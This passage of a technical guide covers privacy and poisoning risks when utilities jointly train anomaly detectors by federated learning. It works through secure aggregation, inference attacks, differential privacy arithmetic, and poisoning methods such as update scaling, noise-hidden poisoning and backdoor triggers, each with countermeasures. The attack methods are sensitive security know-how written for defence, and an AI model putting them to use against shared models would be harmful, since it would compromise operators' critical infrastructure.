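The protection may also need to last for decades. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, point out that infrastructure systems often stay in service for more than 20 to 30 years, and that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman. Someone who stores today's public keys and masked updates might then be able to recalculate the masks. Emmaka and Tran's design has this weakness even though it uses CKKS, which belongs to a family of schemes that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers, because only its Diffie–Hellman masks stop the coordinator from reading each update. A federation whose plant data will still be sensitive in 20 years should replace Diffie–Hellman with a scheme such as Kyber, which NIST has standardised.

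### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, often called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot read. The coordinator's program for combining updates runs there. Before sending its update, each operator gets a signed fingerprint of the program from the processor, a step called remote attestation, and compares it with the fingerprint of the code the federation approved. If they match, the operator encrypts its update so that only the protected program can decrypt it.

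The program inside the enclave works on unencrypted numbers, so it avoids the heavy arithmetic of Paillier. It could also inspect each update for poisoning, which is much harder when updates are masked or homomorphically encrypted.

The operators have to trust the chip maker, the approved program and whoever has physical access to the server. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves, including the keys the processors used to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make a fake enclave look genuine. Hardware protection therefore needs prompt security updates and a server run by someone the operators already trust fairly well.

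### What the total can still reveal

All these methods give the coordinator the total of the updates by design. If only one operator takes part, the total is its update. If two take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's.

Combining updates from more operators may not be enough to protect their records. If ten operators use FedSGD and each computes a gradient on eight records, the average of their gradients is the gradient of a single batch of 80 records. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack recovered nearly all the images in batches of up to 128.

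Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) note in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that secure aggregation should also hide whose data an attacker has recovered. This works less well for plants than for phones, because a plant's data can itself identify the owner. For example, a window of readings from a tank 12 metres deep identifies its owner if only one member has such a tank.

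The countermeasure is to require a minimum number of participants, which each operator's own software must enforce because a malicious coordinator would ignore it. To choose the number, operators can repeat their audit of individual updates on sums of updates. One utility can do this alone by producing updates from several of its plants or time periods, adding them up and attacking the sum.

A coordinator can also work out one operator's update by comparing totals from different rounds. If A, B and C take part in one round, the total is 67. If only B and C train the same model in the next, the total is 55, and the difference, 12, is A's update. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack based on this idea. It needs a server that keeps sending the same model, users who train on the same data every time, and a record of who took part. They consider it inapplicable to large networks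 of phones, but a federation of utilities comes much closer to meeting these conditions. To block the attack, an operator's software can refuse to train the same model again with a different group.

The coordinator must not receive the same information by another route. Hiding the updates does not hide record counts and test scores if operators report them separately, as in the hospital platform that Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe. Operators can mask these figures too and reveal only the totals.

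Colluding operators can still use the subtraction described earlier, as when B and C compute 67 − 30 − 25 = 12. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a coordinator and its colluders learn nothing beyond the total of the other operators' updates if there are fewer colluders than the recovery threshold. But when there is only one other operator, that total is that operator's update, unless the federation adds noise.

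A federation can defend against collusion by counting independent organisations instead of members. If one company owns four of the ten utilities, or one contractor runs the training software at four of them, the federation should treat those four as one group that might collude. The minimum number of participants should be high enough to hide each remaining utility's update even if they do.

### A different model for each operator

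A malicious coordinator can get around secure aggregation without breaking any cryptography. Pasquini and colleagues showed that the coordinator can send the real model to one operator and an altered model to the others. The altered model has a layer whose parameters give every ReLU neuron a negative input, which makes the gradients zero. If A is the target and its update is 12, B and C contribute zeros, so the total is 12 + 0 + 0 = 12, which is A's update. The attack takes one round and works for any number of operators.

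B and C could notice that their gradients are zero, but A sees nothing unusual. The team also built a version that is much harder to notice. It changes the network so that two parameters receive a gradient only if the target's batch contains a chosen record. Everyone else's gradient for those parameters is kept at zero. If the total for the two parameters is not zero, the coordinator learns that the target probably has the record. In tests on images, the attack was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128, and more than 96% of the time in the worst case. The same technique can look for a kind of record, such as pictures of red cars. An attacker might use it to try to detect a particular fault at a plant.

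Either of two countermeasures prevents a coordinator from sending different models to different operators. One is for operators to compare model fingerprints, as described earlier, before releasing any updates. They can do this through the coordinator if they sign the fingerprints. The comparison adds an exchange of messages, although operators can sometimes combine it with the setup for the masks.

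They can also make each mask depend on the model as well as the shared secret. Suppose A receives the real model and adds the masks 40 and 17, while B and C receive the altered one and calculate 73 and 88 for the masks they share with A. B and C's mask with each other still cancels, so the total is

12 + 40 + 17 − 73 − 88 = −92, which becomes 8

The coordinator gets a random-looking number instead of A's update. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this needs no extra messages, but both methods require operators to have one another's genuine public keys. Neither method suits asynchronous training, in which operators work on different versions of the model by design. Each operator must still inspect the model before training, in case everyone received the same harmful one.

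Buyers should ask whether a protocol includes this check, because one described as secure against malicious coordinators may leave it out. Rajabi and Toorani's version for malicious coordinators checks public keys and participant lists, but its published steps do not include comparing the models.

A malicious coordinator could also announce a false total. Rajabi and Toorani tested an independent notary that receives a few check values from each operator, which everyone can compare with the announced total. The notary roughly doubled the protocol's traffic, and this check does not detect a coordinator that leaves an operator out of both the total and the list of participants.

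### Choosing a method for five, ten or fifty operators

Pairwise masks are the best default for infrastructure operators because they need no shared private key or special processor and add little overhead at this scale. Homomorphic encryption makes sense if the operators already have a key holder they trust to stay independent of the coordinator. Trusted hardware is worth considering if the coordinator must examine individual updates. Protocols such as *DisAgg* (2026), which its developers tested with more than 10,000 clients, address a scaling problem that these federations do not have.

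The table allows for just under a third of the operators colluding with the coordinator. For ten and fifty operators, it uses the thresholds of Bonawitz and colleagues.

| | Five operators | Ten operators | Fifty operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Pairwise masks without dropout recovery | Pairwise masks with secret shares and signed participant lists | The same as for ten |
| Fewest participants in a round | 5 | 7 | 34 |
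| Possible colluders | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Honest updates in the smallest total | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| If an operator is missing | Repeat the round with all five and new masks | Continue with up to three missing | Continue with up to 16 missing |
| Check on the model | Compare signed fingerprints | Compare signed fingerprints or use masks that depend on the model | Use masks that depend on the model |

A group of five operators should finish a round only when all five have sent their updates. If one is missing and another colludes with the coordinator, the total contains only three honest updates. With all five present, one colluder leaves four honest updates, so if an audit can still recover confidential readings from totals of four plants' updates, the operators should change the training settings, add noise or find more members before they start.

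## Limiting what the trained model reveals

Secure aggregation does not limit what members, contractors and former members can learn from the combined model. They could try to learn three kinds of things:

- *Membership inference* decides whether a given record was in the training data.
- *Attribute inference* fills in a missing value in a record that the attacker otherwise knows, such as whether a backup pump was running at a time when the tank levels and flows are known.
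- *Property inference* learns a general fact about an operator's data that the model was not meant to reveal, such as that the plant had an outage.

### Which facts matter

For household electricity data, the main concern is what the model reveals about one home. Zhang and Mustafa (2026) explain in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* that software can use a home's total consumption to work out which appliances are running, and so infer people's habits.

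Property inference is usually a greater danger to a plant than membership inference. An attacker who already holds a window of a plant's telemetry gains little by confirming that the plant trained on it, and the list of federation members is rarely secret. It is more useful to a saboteur to learn which make of controller the plant uses, or that its standby pump failed twice last winter.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is a minor privacy risk because a general fact about a dataset seldom reveals anything about a particular person. It allows that the risk may be greater in federated learning if one client's data concern only one or a few subjects. Infrastructure fits that exception, since a utility's data may describe a single plant. A fact can also be sensitive without concerning a person. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks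 Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) treats a dataset's general properties as confidential when they relate to proprietary information.

The same paper describes how such an attack works. The attacker trains many imitation models on datasets that contain different proportions of the property, gives them all the same inputs, and trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from their outputs. The attacker then runs the classifier on the real model's outputs, without needing to see its parameters. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a variant that tests only whether the property appears in the data at all, which is the form a question about an outage would take.

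An autoencoder may make it easier to infer what kinds of plant supplied the training data, because it reconstructs familiar conditions well. If the shared detector accurately reconstructs readings from a desalination process, some member probably treats seawater. *Whispers of Data* (2025) studies attacks that estimate how often each label occurs in the training data. Against a model that classifies faults, such an attack would estimate how often a plant suffers each kind of fault.

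### Tracing a fact to one operator

An attacker gains more from learning which of ten utilities had an outage than from learning that one of them did. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) show in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* that an attacker can calculate which member it was if different members take part in different training rounds.

The attacker can be the coordinator or a member that knows who took part. It follows the protocol, so nobody can detect it. Using similar data of its own, it builds a formula that gives an update a high score if the update shows signs of, say, a particular record. The formula is linear, so the score of a total is the sum of the members' scores. Suppose that an update scores about 10 with the record and about 0 without it, and that the attacker sees these totals:

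A + B = 10

A + C = 11

B + C = 1

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 2A = 20. A therefore scores 10, B scores 0 and C scores 1, so A has the record. In practice scores vary from round to round, so the attacker looks for the best fit over many rounds. Unlike the subtraction attack described earlier, this one doesn't need the coordinator to send the same model twice.

If A, B and C all take part in every round, the attacker learns only the sum A + B + C each time and cannot separate them. Ten utilities that always train together are therefore much safer from this attack than phones that join only some rounds. A protocol that continues with up to three members missing loses some of that safety, so the utilities should repeat a round with everyone present when they can wait.

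### A coordinator that plants a question in the model

In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, Gomes, Mendes and Vilela (2025) study a malicious coordinator that knows everything about a record except one yes-or-no attribute. Their attack can infer that attribute despite secure aggregation.

The coordinator alters one neuron and the weights leading into it, then sends the model to everyone. It chooses an activation function whose slope is positive for inputs above zero, negative just below zero, and almost zero far below that. Using similar data of its own, it trains the neuron so that the target record lands above zero if the answer is yes and just below zero if the answer is no. All other records should land far below zero and contribute almost nothing. The sign of that neuron's gradient in the total then gives the answer.

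The team tested the attack on a model that classifies photographs of celebrities and on one that predicts how people answer permission requests on their phones. They scored it on a scale where guessing gets 50% and a perfect attack gets 100%, counting only results with a false-alarm rate of up to 25%. On the photographs, the attack scored close to or above 80% for all six attributes, and over 90% at best. On the phone data, it passed 70% for only a few attributes. For three of the four attributes, it did no better on records in the training data than on records outside it, so in those cases the attacker was probably just inferring the missing value from the rest of the record.

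Neither dataset resembles telemetry. To use this attack on a plant, a coordinator would need nearly all the plant's readings for the targeted moment. The attack therefore seems a greater threat to households whose meter data someone else already holds than to plants.

Inspecting the model before training, as recommended earlier, can also catch this kind of tampering. Gomes and colleagues compared each neuron's weights with those from the previous round and restored the old weights wherever the change looked abnormal. The comparison detected almost every attack, but the team chose the alarm threshold that worked best in those same experiments.

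### Membership inference on electricity forecasts

Recipients of a finished forecasting model can attack it without altering anything. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that forecast a customer's next 20 hours of electricity consumption from the previous 100. They trained each model centrally on 20 customers and tried to tell those customers from 20 others by requesting forecasts, without seeing the model's parameters.

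Most of the attacks use imitation models (64 in this study), some trained on the customer's data and others not. Suppose the first group's error on a given window averages 5 kWh and the second group's averages 8 kWh. If the real model's error is 5.2 kWh, the window was probably in its training data. To identify a whole customer, the attacker combines the scores from all 14,881 of that customer's overlapping windows.

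An attack needs a low false-alarm rate, because an attacker who labels everyone a member identifies every true member but learns nothing. The table gives the share of true members that the best attack identified. N-HiTS is a recent forecasting network, and LSTM is an older recurrent one.

| Target | False-alarm rate | Imitation models can train on the suspects' data | Imitation models train only on other customers |
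|---|---|---|---|
| One window, N-HiTS | 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| One window, LSTM | 0.1% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Whole customer, N-HiTS | 0% | 73% | 13% |
| Whole customer, LSTM | 0% | 38% | 9% |

Random guessing would identify 0.1% of the windows, so 6.7% is 67 times better than chance. For whole customers, the chance level is about 5%, because a member scored at random has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all 20 outsiders. The results in the last column are not far above that level, but 73% is a serious leak. The 73% is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of about 20 points, and the "0%" false-alarm rate was measured on only 20 outsiders per run.

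The customers that Johansson and colleagues call households look more like businesses or large buildings than ordinary homes. They kept only customers with an average load equivalent to at least 50 kilowatts, while the London household in the earlier anonymisation example was using about 0.7 kilowatts.

The strongest attacks assume that the attacker already has all of the customer's readings, which leaves little to discover. Johansson and Olsson (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Models*, the thesis behind the paper, accept that membership inference may be impractical as an attack but recommend it as a measure of leakage. An operator can add it to the audit described earlier. The audit should test whole customers or whole plants as well as single windows, because testing only windows could make a 73% leak look like a 7% one.

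The experiments also suggest two simple precautions. Models trained on more customers leaked less, and models that forecast less far ahead leaked less at the level of single windows. Hiding the parameters is not enough, because these attacks used only forecasts. Stopping training before the model overfits, the usual precaution, did not prevent the leak either.

Some published defences look better than they are because their developers report the attack's average accuracy. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, reports that one family of defences typically cuts the accuracy of membership attacks to about 50–55%, where guessing gives 50%, with little harm to the model. But an attack with 55% accuracy could still identify one member in five with certainty. If half the candidates are members, those identified make up 10% of all candidates, and guessing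 the rest gives a total accuracy of 10% + 90% / 2 = 55%.

### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit, enforced by added noise, on how much one record or one operator can change the output. It holds against any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and however people use the model later. Formally, for any set of possible outputs,

P(output with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(output without the unit) + δ

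and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The *unit* is whatever the federation decides to protect, such as one record. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.

The formula limits membership inference. If an attack has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it can identify at most e^ε × 1% + δ of the true members, which is about 2.7% when ε = 1. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, 2025) lists ε values published by large organisations, including 2.64 for Google, 2 to 16 for Apple and 19.61 for the US Census Bureau. By the same formula, 2.64 allows about 14%, while 16 and 19.61 allow practically 100%. These systems protect different things, so their ε values cannot be used to rank them. Still, a supplier's statement that its product "uses differential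 privacy" means little without ε and the unit of protection.

The usual method has two steps. The first, *clipping*, scales down any update whose length exceeds a set limit, C. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the update (3, 4) has length 5, and clipping it to C = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Without this limit, an update could be too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. The second step adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero) to every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ (sigma) sets the strength of the protection.

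The utilities can add the noise themselves before masking their updates, so they do not have to trust the coordinator to do it. If all ten are honest and present, each can add noise with standard deviation σC / √10, and the combined noise has standard deviation σC. But the secure aggregation settings given earlier allow three members to be missing and three more to collude, which could leave only four honest shares of noise. Each utility should therefore add noise with standard deviation σC / 2, so that four shares still combine to σC.

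### Protecting a whole utility

Suppose the ten utilities want to hide everything about any one of them. They clip each update to a maximum length of C and add noise with standard deviation σC to the sum, where σ = 1. The detector has one million parameters.

Dividing the sum by ten to get the average leaves noise of 0.1C in each parameter. Over a million parameters, its length is about

0.1C × √1,000,000 = 100C

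The average of ten clipped updates has a length of at most C, so the noise is at least 100 times as long. With 10,000 participants, the noise in each parameter would be 0.0001C and its total length 0.1C. The same protection is therefore manageable for a model trained by thousands of phones, but its noise would overwhelm one trained by ten utilities. Kerkouche and colleagues likewise observe that federations of companies usually have too few members to offset the noise.

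The comparison is slightly too pessimistic because the noise points in random directions. Only about 0.1C of it lies along the direction of the signal, so some information survives. But each round moves the model up to C in a useful direction and about 100C in useless ones, which would normally ruin a neural network. The noise harms small models much less. For a simple forecasting formula with 100 parameters, its length would be 0.1C × √100 = C, which might be tolerable.

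Even this much noise gives very little protection over a full training run. Each round gives the attacker another look at the data. After T rounds, the best possible attack with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect whether a given utility took part with probability

Φ(√T / σ − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For 25 rounds with σ = 1, this is Φ(5 − 2.33) = Φ(2.67), or about 99.6%. Raising σ to 5 lowers it to Φ(1 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.33), or about 9%, but makes the noise five times larger, with a length of 500C.

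These detection rates are upper limits for an attacker who knows everything except whether the utility took part. Real attackers know less and would do worse, but a guarantee that allows 99.6% detection gives an operator no good reason to feel protected.

The utilities need more noise than this. Everyone knows who the ten members are, so the noise has to hide what a member's data contain rather than whether it took part. Replacing one utility's data can change the sum by up to 2C instead of C, because the update could reverse direction. With σ = 5, this raises the limit from 9% to 37%, and getting back to 9% takes σ = 10.

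### Protecting something smaller

The noise becomes affordable if the utilities protect a smaller unit. To protect single records, each utility clips the gradient of every record to length C before adding them up. The sum then has 100,000 contributions instead of ten, so the same noise matters far less. In general, the noise in the average has length

σ × C × √(number of parameters) / (number of units)

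The table uses σ = 5, a million parameters and 25 steps on all the data, so an attacker trying to determine whether one unit was included faces the same 9% limit in every row. It assumes each utility's 10,000 records cover 1,000 days. The household row describes a different federation, made up of ten electricity suppliers with 5,000 homes each. In every row, C limits one unit's contribution, so the signal is at most C.

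| Unit protected | Number of units | Length of the noise | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 100,000 | 0.05C | Anything that shows in several records |
| One household's history | 50,000 | 0.1C | Facts about a supplier's customers in general |
| One day at one plant | 10,000 | 0.5C | Longer outages; equipment; normal operation |
| One week at one plant | About 1,430 | 3.5C | Outages of more than a week; equipment; normal operation |
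| One whole utility | 10 | 500C | Little about any one member |

Protecting individual records takes one ten-thousandth of the noise needed to protect whole utilities. Each utility could also add the full amount of noise to its own sum without relying on the others, which would increase the noise in the average by a factor of √10, to about 0.16C.

Real training usually takes more than 25 steps, and σ must grow with the square root of the number of steps to keep the same limit. With 2,500 steps, σ would be 50 and the record-level noise would be 0.5C. Using a random sample of the records at each step reduces the noise needed for a given guarantee, because each record is used less often, but the average then covers fewer records.

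Record-level protection is weak for infrastructure data because the data are repetitive. Suppose a pump failure lasts half a day and shows in five records. Together they can move the sum by 5C, which raises the limit on detecting the failure back to 99.6%. Overlapping windows make this worse. In the experiments of Johansson and colleagues, each window covers 120 hours and a new one starts every hour, so a single reading can appear in 120 records, and protecting one record does not protect that reading.

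The operator should therefore base the unit on the longest event it needs to hide. For household data, the unit should be a home's entire history, which is still practical for suppliers with thousands of customers. For a plant, it could be a day or a week. The software then has to clip the combined contribution of all records from that day or week and discard any window that crosses into the next.

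No practical privacy setting hides a fact that is always true of a plant, such as the type of pump it uses, because the model is meant to learn how the members' plants normally behave, and the pump affects that behavior. An operator can leave out inputs that identify its equipment, or exclude the weeks of a sensitive outage from training, though a detector trained without outage data may treat the next outage as an attack. If neither option is acceptable, the operator has to limit who receives the model or stay out of the federation.

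### What the noise costs in accuracy

Noise length is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Hossain and colleagues simulated a smart-meter network in which each participant clips its update and adds its own noise, and trained a model on household electricity data. The model's error rose as they added more noise by tightening ε from 1.0 towards 0.5, even when nobody was attacking.

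A utility should not use the size of that increase for planning. The dataset has about two million readings, one per minute for just under four years, which is what a single home would produce. The simulated participants were therefore slices of one home's record, not customers with different habits. The experiments used between 30 and 3,000 participants per round, so even the smallest experiment had three times as many participants as the ten-utility federation.

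An operator can measure how much the noise reduces accuracy on its own data by training the same model without noise and then with several values of σ, using a few random seeds for each. For a forecast, it can compare the added error with the gain from federating. In the earlier example, federated training cut the forecast error from 7% to 6.5%, so noise that added half a percentage point of error would remove the whole benefit.

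Clipping shrinks the largest gradients most, and these tend to come from unusual records. If an attack detector trains on examples of attacks or faults, those are the records it most needs to learn from. The operator should therefore check not only the average score but also how many attacks of each type the detector still catches at the same false alarm rate. The operator should also try clipping without noise, because if clipping alone lowers detection, the model may need a larger clipping threshold C rather than a smaller noise level σ.

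### Poisoned updates inside the noise

Privacy noise can also help an attacker who wants to damage the model. Suppose that a coordinator without secure aggregation checks each update for unusual values, and that honest values for one parameter lie within 2 of the expected value. If every utility now adds noise of up to 10, the coordinator has to accept anything within 12 to avoid rejecting honest utilities. A compromised utility can leave out its own noise and use the whole range to push the parameter in a harmful direction.

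Hossain and colleagues built an attack on this principle. The compromised participants add noise with the same spread as everyone else's, but centred √(2γ) standard deviations from zero, where γ (gamma) is the strength of the poisoning. With γ = 1, the shift is about 1.4 standard deviations. A single value from this distribution looks much like the noise an honest participant adds. Over many participants and rounds, however, the honest participants' noise tends to cancel out, while the shift accumulates in one direction.

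The attackers also adjust γ in every round by comparing the shared model's error on their own data with its average over earlier rounds. If the error has risen sharply, they stop poisoning for a round to avoid attention. If it is much lower, they poison more strongly, and if it has barely changed, they poison slightly less.

The researchers used ε = 0.7 and three detectors to compare this attack with a cruder one that sends random parameters. The figures are the detectors' accuracy in the cases the paper highlights.

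| Detector | Compromised participants | Against random parameters | Against hidden poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the other updates | 30% | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Effect on the model's error | 10% | 86.8% | 74.2% |
| Both | 10% | 94.6% | 80.8% |

The attack did not always go unnoticed, because its large early shifts made it easy to spot when the first detector had a looser setting and 30% of participants were compromised. The attack also only lowers the model's overall accuracy. The paper leaves to future work the case where an attacker trains the model to miss one kind of attack, which is more dangerous for a utility.

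As a defence, Hossain and colleagues propose choosing ε before training, using a program that balances privacy against the model's error both with and without an attack. In their simulation, this gave values of about 0.98 and 1.31. Ten utilities could more simply test a few noise levels with one simulated attacker among them and reject any level at which the attacker does unacceptable harm.

Choosing a record rather than a whole utility as the unit of privacy also makes it much harder for an attacker to hide a poisoned update in the noise. Suppose each utility adds the full noise to its own contribution, with σ = 5. If the unit is a whole utility, the noise in each update has a length of 5,000C. If the unit is a record, each utility divides its noisy sum by its 10,000 records, which reduces the length of the noise to 0.5C.

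## Estimating the damage a compromised operator can do

An intruder who controls one of ten utilities could make the shared detector worse at everything, or make it ignore one kind of attack but still catch the rest. The size of the damage depends on what the intruder can change there and on how much of the relevant training data the utility holds.

### What the attacker changes, and why

*Data poisoning* means corrupting the training data so that an otherwise normal update harms the model. *Model poisoning* means altering the update before sending it. Someone who can write to a plant's archive of past telemetry can poison data without touching the training software, but model poisoning requires control of the machine that trains the model. *Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning* (Bouacida and Mohapatra, 2021) points out that an attacker with that control can also change the training settings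 and adapt the attack from one round to the next.

Model poisoning is a stronger attack than data poisoning. As Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Back to the Drawing Board*, an attacker who writes the update directly can send any values, not just those that some data would produce.

The damage depends as much on the attacker's aim as on the method. An *untargeted* attack makes the model worse on all inputs, for example by sending random numbers or reversing the sign of an honest update. Members would probably notice a detector that raised false alarms everywhere, and could restore the previous version. A loss of a few points of accuracy is harder to notice because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues observe, nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without the attack. A *targeted* attack makes the model fail only on chosen cases, which is more useful to someone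 who plans to break into a plant later.

*Label flipping*, the simplest form of data poisoning, works on detectors that learn from labelled examples. The attacker relabels records of an attack as normal, trains as usual and sends the resulting update. If other members hold correctly labelled records of the same attack, their updates counteract the attacker's.

An autoencoder trains only on data from normal operation, so it has no labels to flip. An attacker can instead add readings that resemble the planned attack to the training data, and the network learns to reconstruct them. If the alarm goes off when the reconstruction error exceeds 0.10 and the attack produces an error of 0.30, the poisoning must bring that error down to 0.10 or less. Honest members have no attack records in their training data, so their updates don't directly push the error back up. Autoencoders may therefore be easier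 to poison than detectors that learn from labelled attacks.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. At a plant, the trigger might be an unusual combination of set-points that the intruder can produce at will. The backdoor makes the detector miss an attack only when the trigger is present, so replaying old attacks, which lack the trigger, would not expose it.

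### How far one update can move the model

In a federation of ten equally weighted utilities, let w be the current shared value of one parameter, and let u_1 to u_10 be the changes that the utilities return. The new value is

w_new = w + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_10) / 10

Suppose w is 3.0 and the attacker wants it to be 5.0. Sending the change of 2.0 would move the shared value by only 0.2. If the attacker multiplies the change by ten and sends 20, while each of the other nine utilities sends 0.01, the result is

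w_new = 3.0 + (20 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 5.009

The attacker can do this for every parameter at once and so replace the whole shared model with its own. The replacement is most exact late in training, when honest updates are small. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of poisoning attacks and defences, gives the general multiplier as n / η, where n is the number of participants and η is a server learning rate by which some coordinators multiply the average. With plain averaging η is 1, so the multiplier for ten utilities is ten.

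A limit on the length of each update prevents this sudden takeover. If the coordinator clips every update to length C before averaging, one utility can shift the model by at most

C / 10

per round. With C = 0.5, the limit is 0.05, and moving the parameter from 3.0 to 5.0 would take at least 40 rounds, even if the other nine utilities did nothing to push it back. Two colluding utilities could do it in 20. The formula also depends on equal weights. In the earlier example, where a compromised utility claimed 90,000 records and gained half the total weight, it could move the model by C/2 per round.

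The limit on update size only slows a patient attacker, and some attacks never reach it. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence against label flipping, notes that flipped labels can produce updates of ordinary size. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may avoid scaling up updates anyway. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that scaling could significantly change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which would draw attention.

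### Why ordinary accuracy hides a targeted attack

Overall scores can stay high after a successful targeted poisoning attack. *Targeted recall*, the share of a chosen set of attacks that a detector still catches, measures the damage directly.

Suppose a test set has 100,000 rows of telemetry, 1,200 of them from attacks. The detector catches 900 of the attack rows and classifies every normal row correctly. Sixty of the attack rows come from attacks that slowly drain a reservoir, and the detector catches 45 of those. Poisoning then makes it miss all 60 and changes nothing else.

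| Measure | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all rows | 99,700 / 100,000 = 99.7% | 99,655 / 100,000 = 99.655% |
| Recall on all attacks | 900 / 1,200 = 75% | 855 / 1,200 = 71.25% |
| Targeted recall | 45 / 60 = 75% | 0 / 60 = 0% |

Accuracy falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. Overall recall falls by 3.75 points, which people could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs. But the detector is now useless against the attack the intruder plans.

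Sixty rows are enough to detect a collapse like this one but not a small drop in recall. If a detector catches 45 of 60 independent rows, its true recall could be from about 64% to 86%. Rows from the same incident are also similar, so 60 rows from a single drained reservoir are closer to one observation than to 60. An operator should collect or simulate several incidents of each kind and report the share of both incidents and rows caught.

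Targeted recall is also limited, because a federation can calculate it only for attacks it has examples of, and a test reveals a backdoor only if it includes the trigger.

### The share of relevant data matters more than the number of attackers

The most useful recent experiment for a small federation has ten clients, although its data are sketches. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a model to recognise ten kinds of drawing and gave the clients different amounts of each kind. In one attack, the compromised clients relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to 20% of their images and labelling them as doughnuts. All clients took part in all 50 rounds, and the coordinator used plain federated averaging.

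| Compromised clients | Circles in training with a false label | Circles mistaken for doughnuts | Training images with the trigger | Triggered images mistaken for doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Three clients that held most of the circles did more damage by label flipping than a different group of five that held only about a fifth of them. The honest clients' correct labels outweighed the false ones until the attackers held most of the examples. No honest client had images with the trigger, so no correct labels counteracted the backdoor, and it became stronger as the number of poisoned images grew. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.8 percentage points, so an accuracy check would probably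 have missed it.

A single attacker achieved almost nothing in either test, but it held only 31 of the 1,381 circles used for training, so the result may not apply to a group of ten utilities. Attack records are scarce among utilities, and one member may hold nearly all the examples of a particular kind. If an intruder takes over that member, false labels could make up most of the relevant data, and the other nine would have few correct examples to outweigh them.

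The experiment also favoured the defenders. The clients trained only the last layer of a network that had already learned the task, which limits what an attacker can teach it. They also followed the protocol and did not scale their updates. Both attacks by three clients were still getting stronger when training stopped. But each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

These findings help explain why published results disagree. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites work that found misclassification rates of up to 56% and a 25% drop in overall accuracy. It also cites a counterargument that false labels can be largely ineffective in a federation because averaging dilutes them. Dilution protects a model when many members hold good examples of the same thing, but not when the attacker holds most of the examples.

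An operator can estimate this exposure before training. Members can count how many examples each one holds of each kind of attack or fault, using secure aggregation or a trusted third party if the counts are confidential. The member with the largest share is the one whose compromise would do the most damage. If one utility in a ten-member federation holds 80% of the examples of a pump attack, the federation should not assume that its detector learned to spot that attack from ten independent sources.

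### Evidence from intrusion detection

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested label flipping on a federated network intrusion detector. They divided CICIDS2017, a public dataset of simulated office traffic and attacks, among three clients, one of which flipped some of its labels.

| Labels the attacker flipped | Accuracy of the shared detector | Accuracy of the attacker's own model |
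|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The shared detector hardly changed even though one of the three clients was malicious. Each client trained 100 decision trees, and the coordinator combined all 300 into a model that decided by vote, so the 200 trees from honest clients could outvote the other 100. Muallem and colleagues expect plain parameter averaging, which this federation did not use, to do worse, and they plan to test it.

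The attack was also crude. It flipped labels at random across the attacker's data instead of concentrating on one kind of intrusion, and the results do not include targeted recall. A client that mislabelled only one rare type of intrusion might barely reduce its own overall accuracy, so the drop in the last column would not reveal it. The last row is also puzzling, because a model trained on labels that are wrong 60% of the time should misclassify most test records, yet this one classified 84% of them correctly. The flipping may have worked differently from the paper's description.

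*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) tests a defended detector against more attackers, with up to half the clients malicious. The test uses N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras. The paper reports accuracy of up to 99.01% and lower attack success rates than rival defences. It assumes that attackers neither collude nor adapt to the defence, so these figures do not cover an intruder who has studied how the federation works.

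Both studies use computer traffic, where the signs of an intrusion, such as many connections in a short time, differ from those in a plant, such as a tank level that falls a little too fast. The water-testbed study by Nijsse and colleagues is the closest to a plant and combines poisoned telemetry with physical checks.

### Evidence from forecasting

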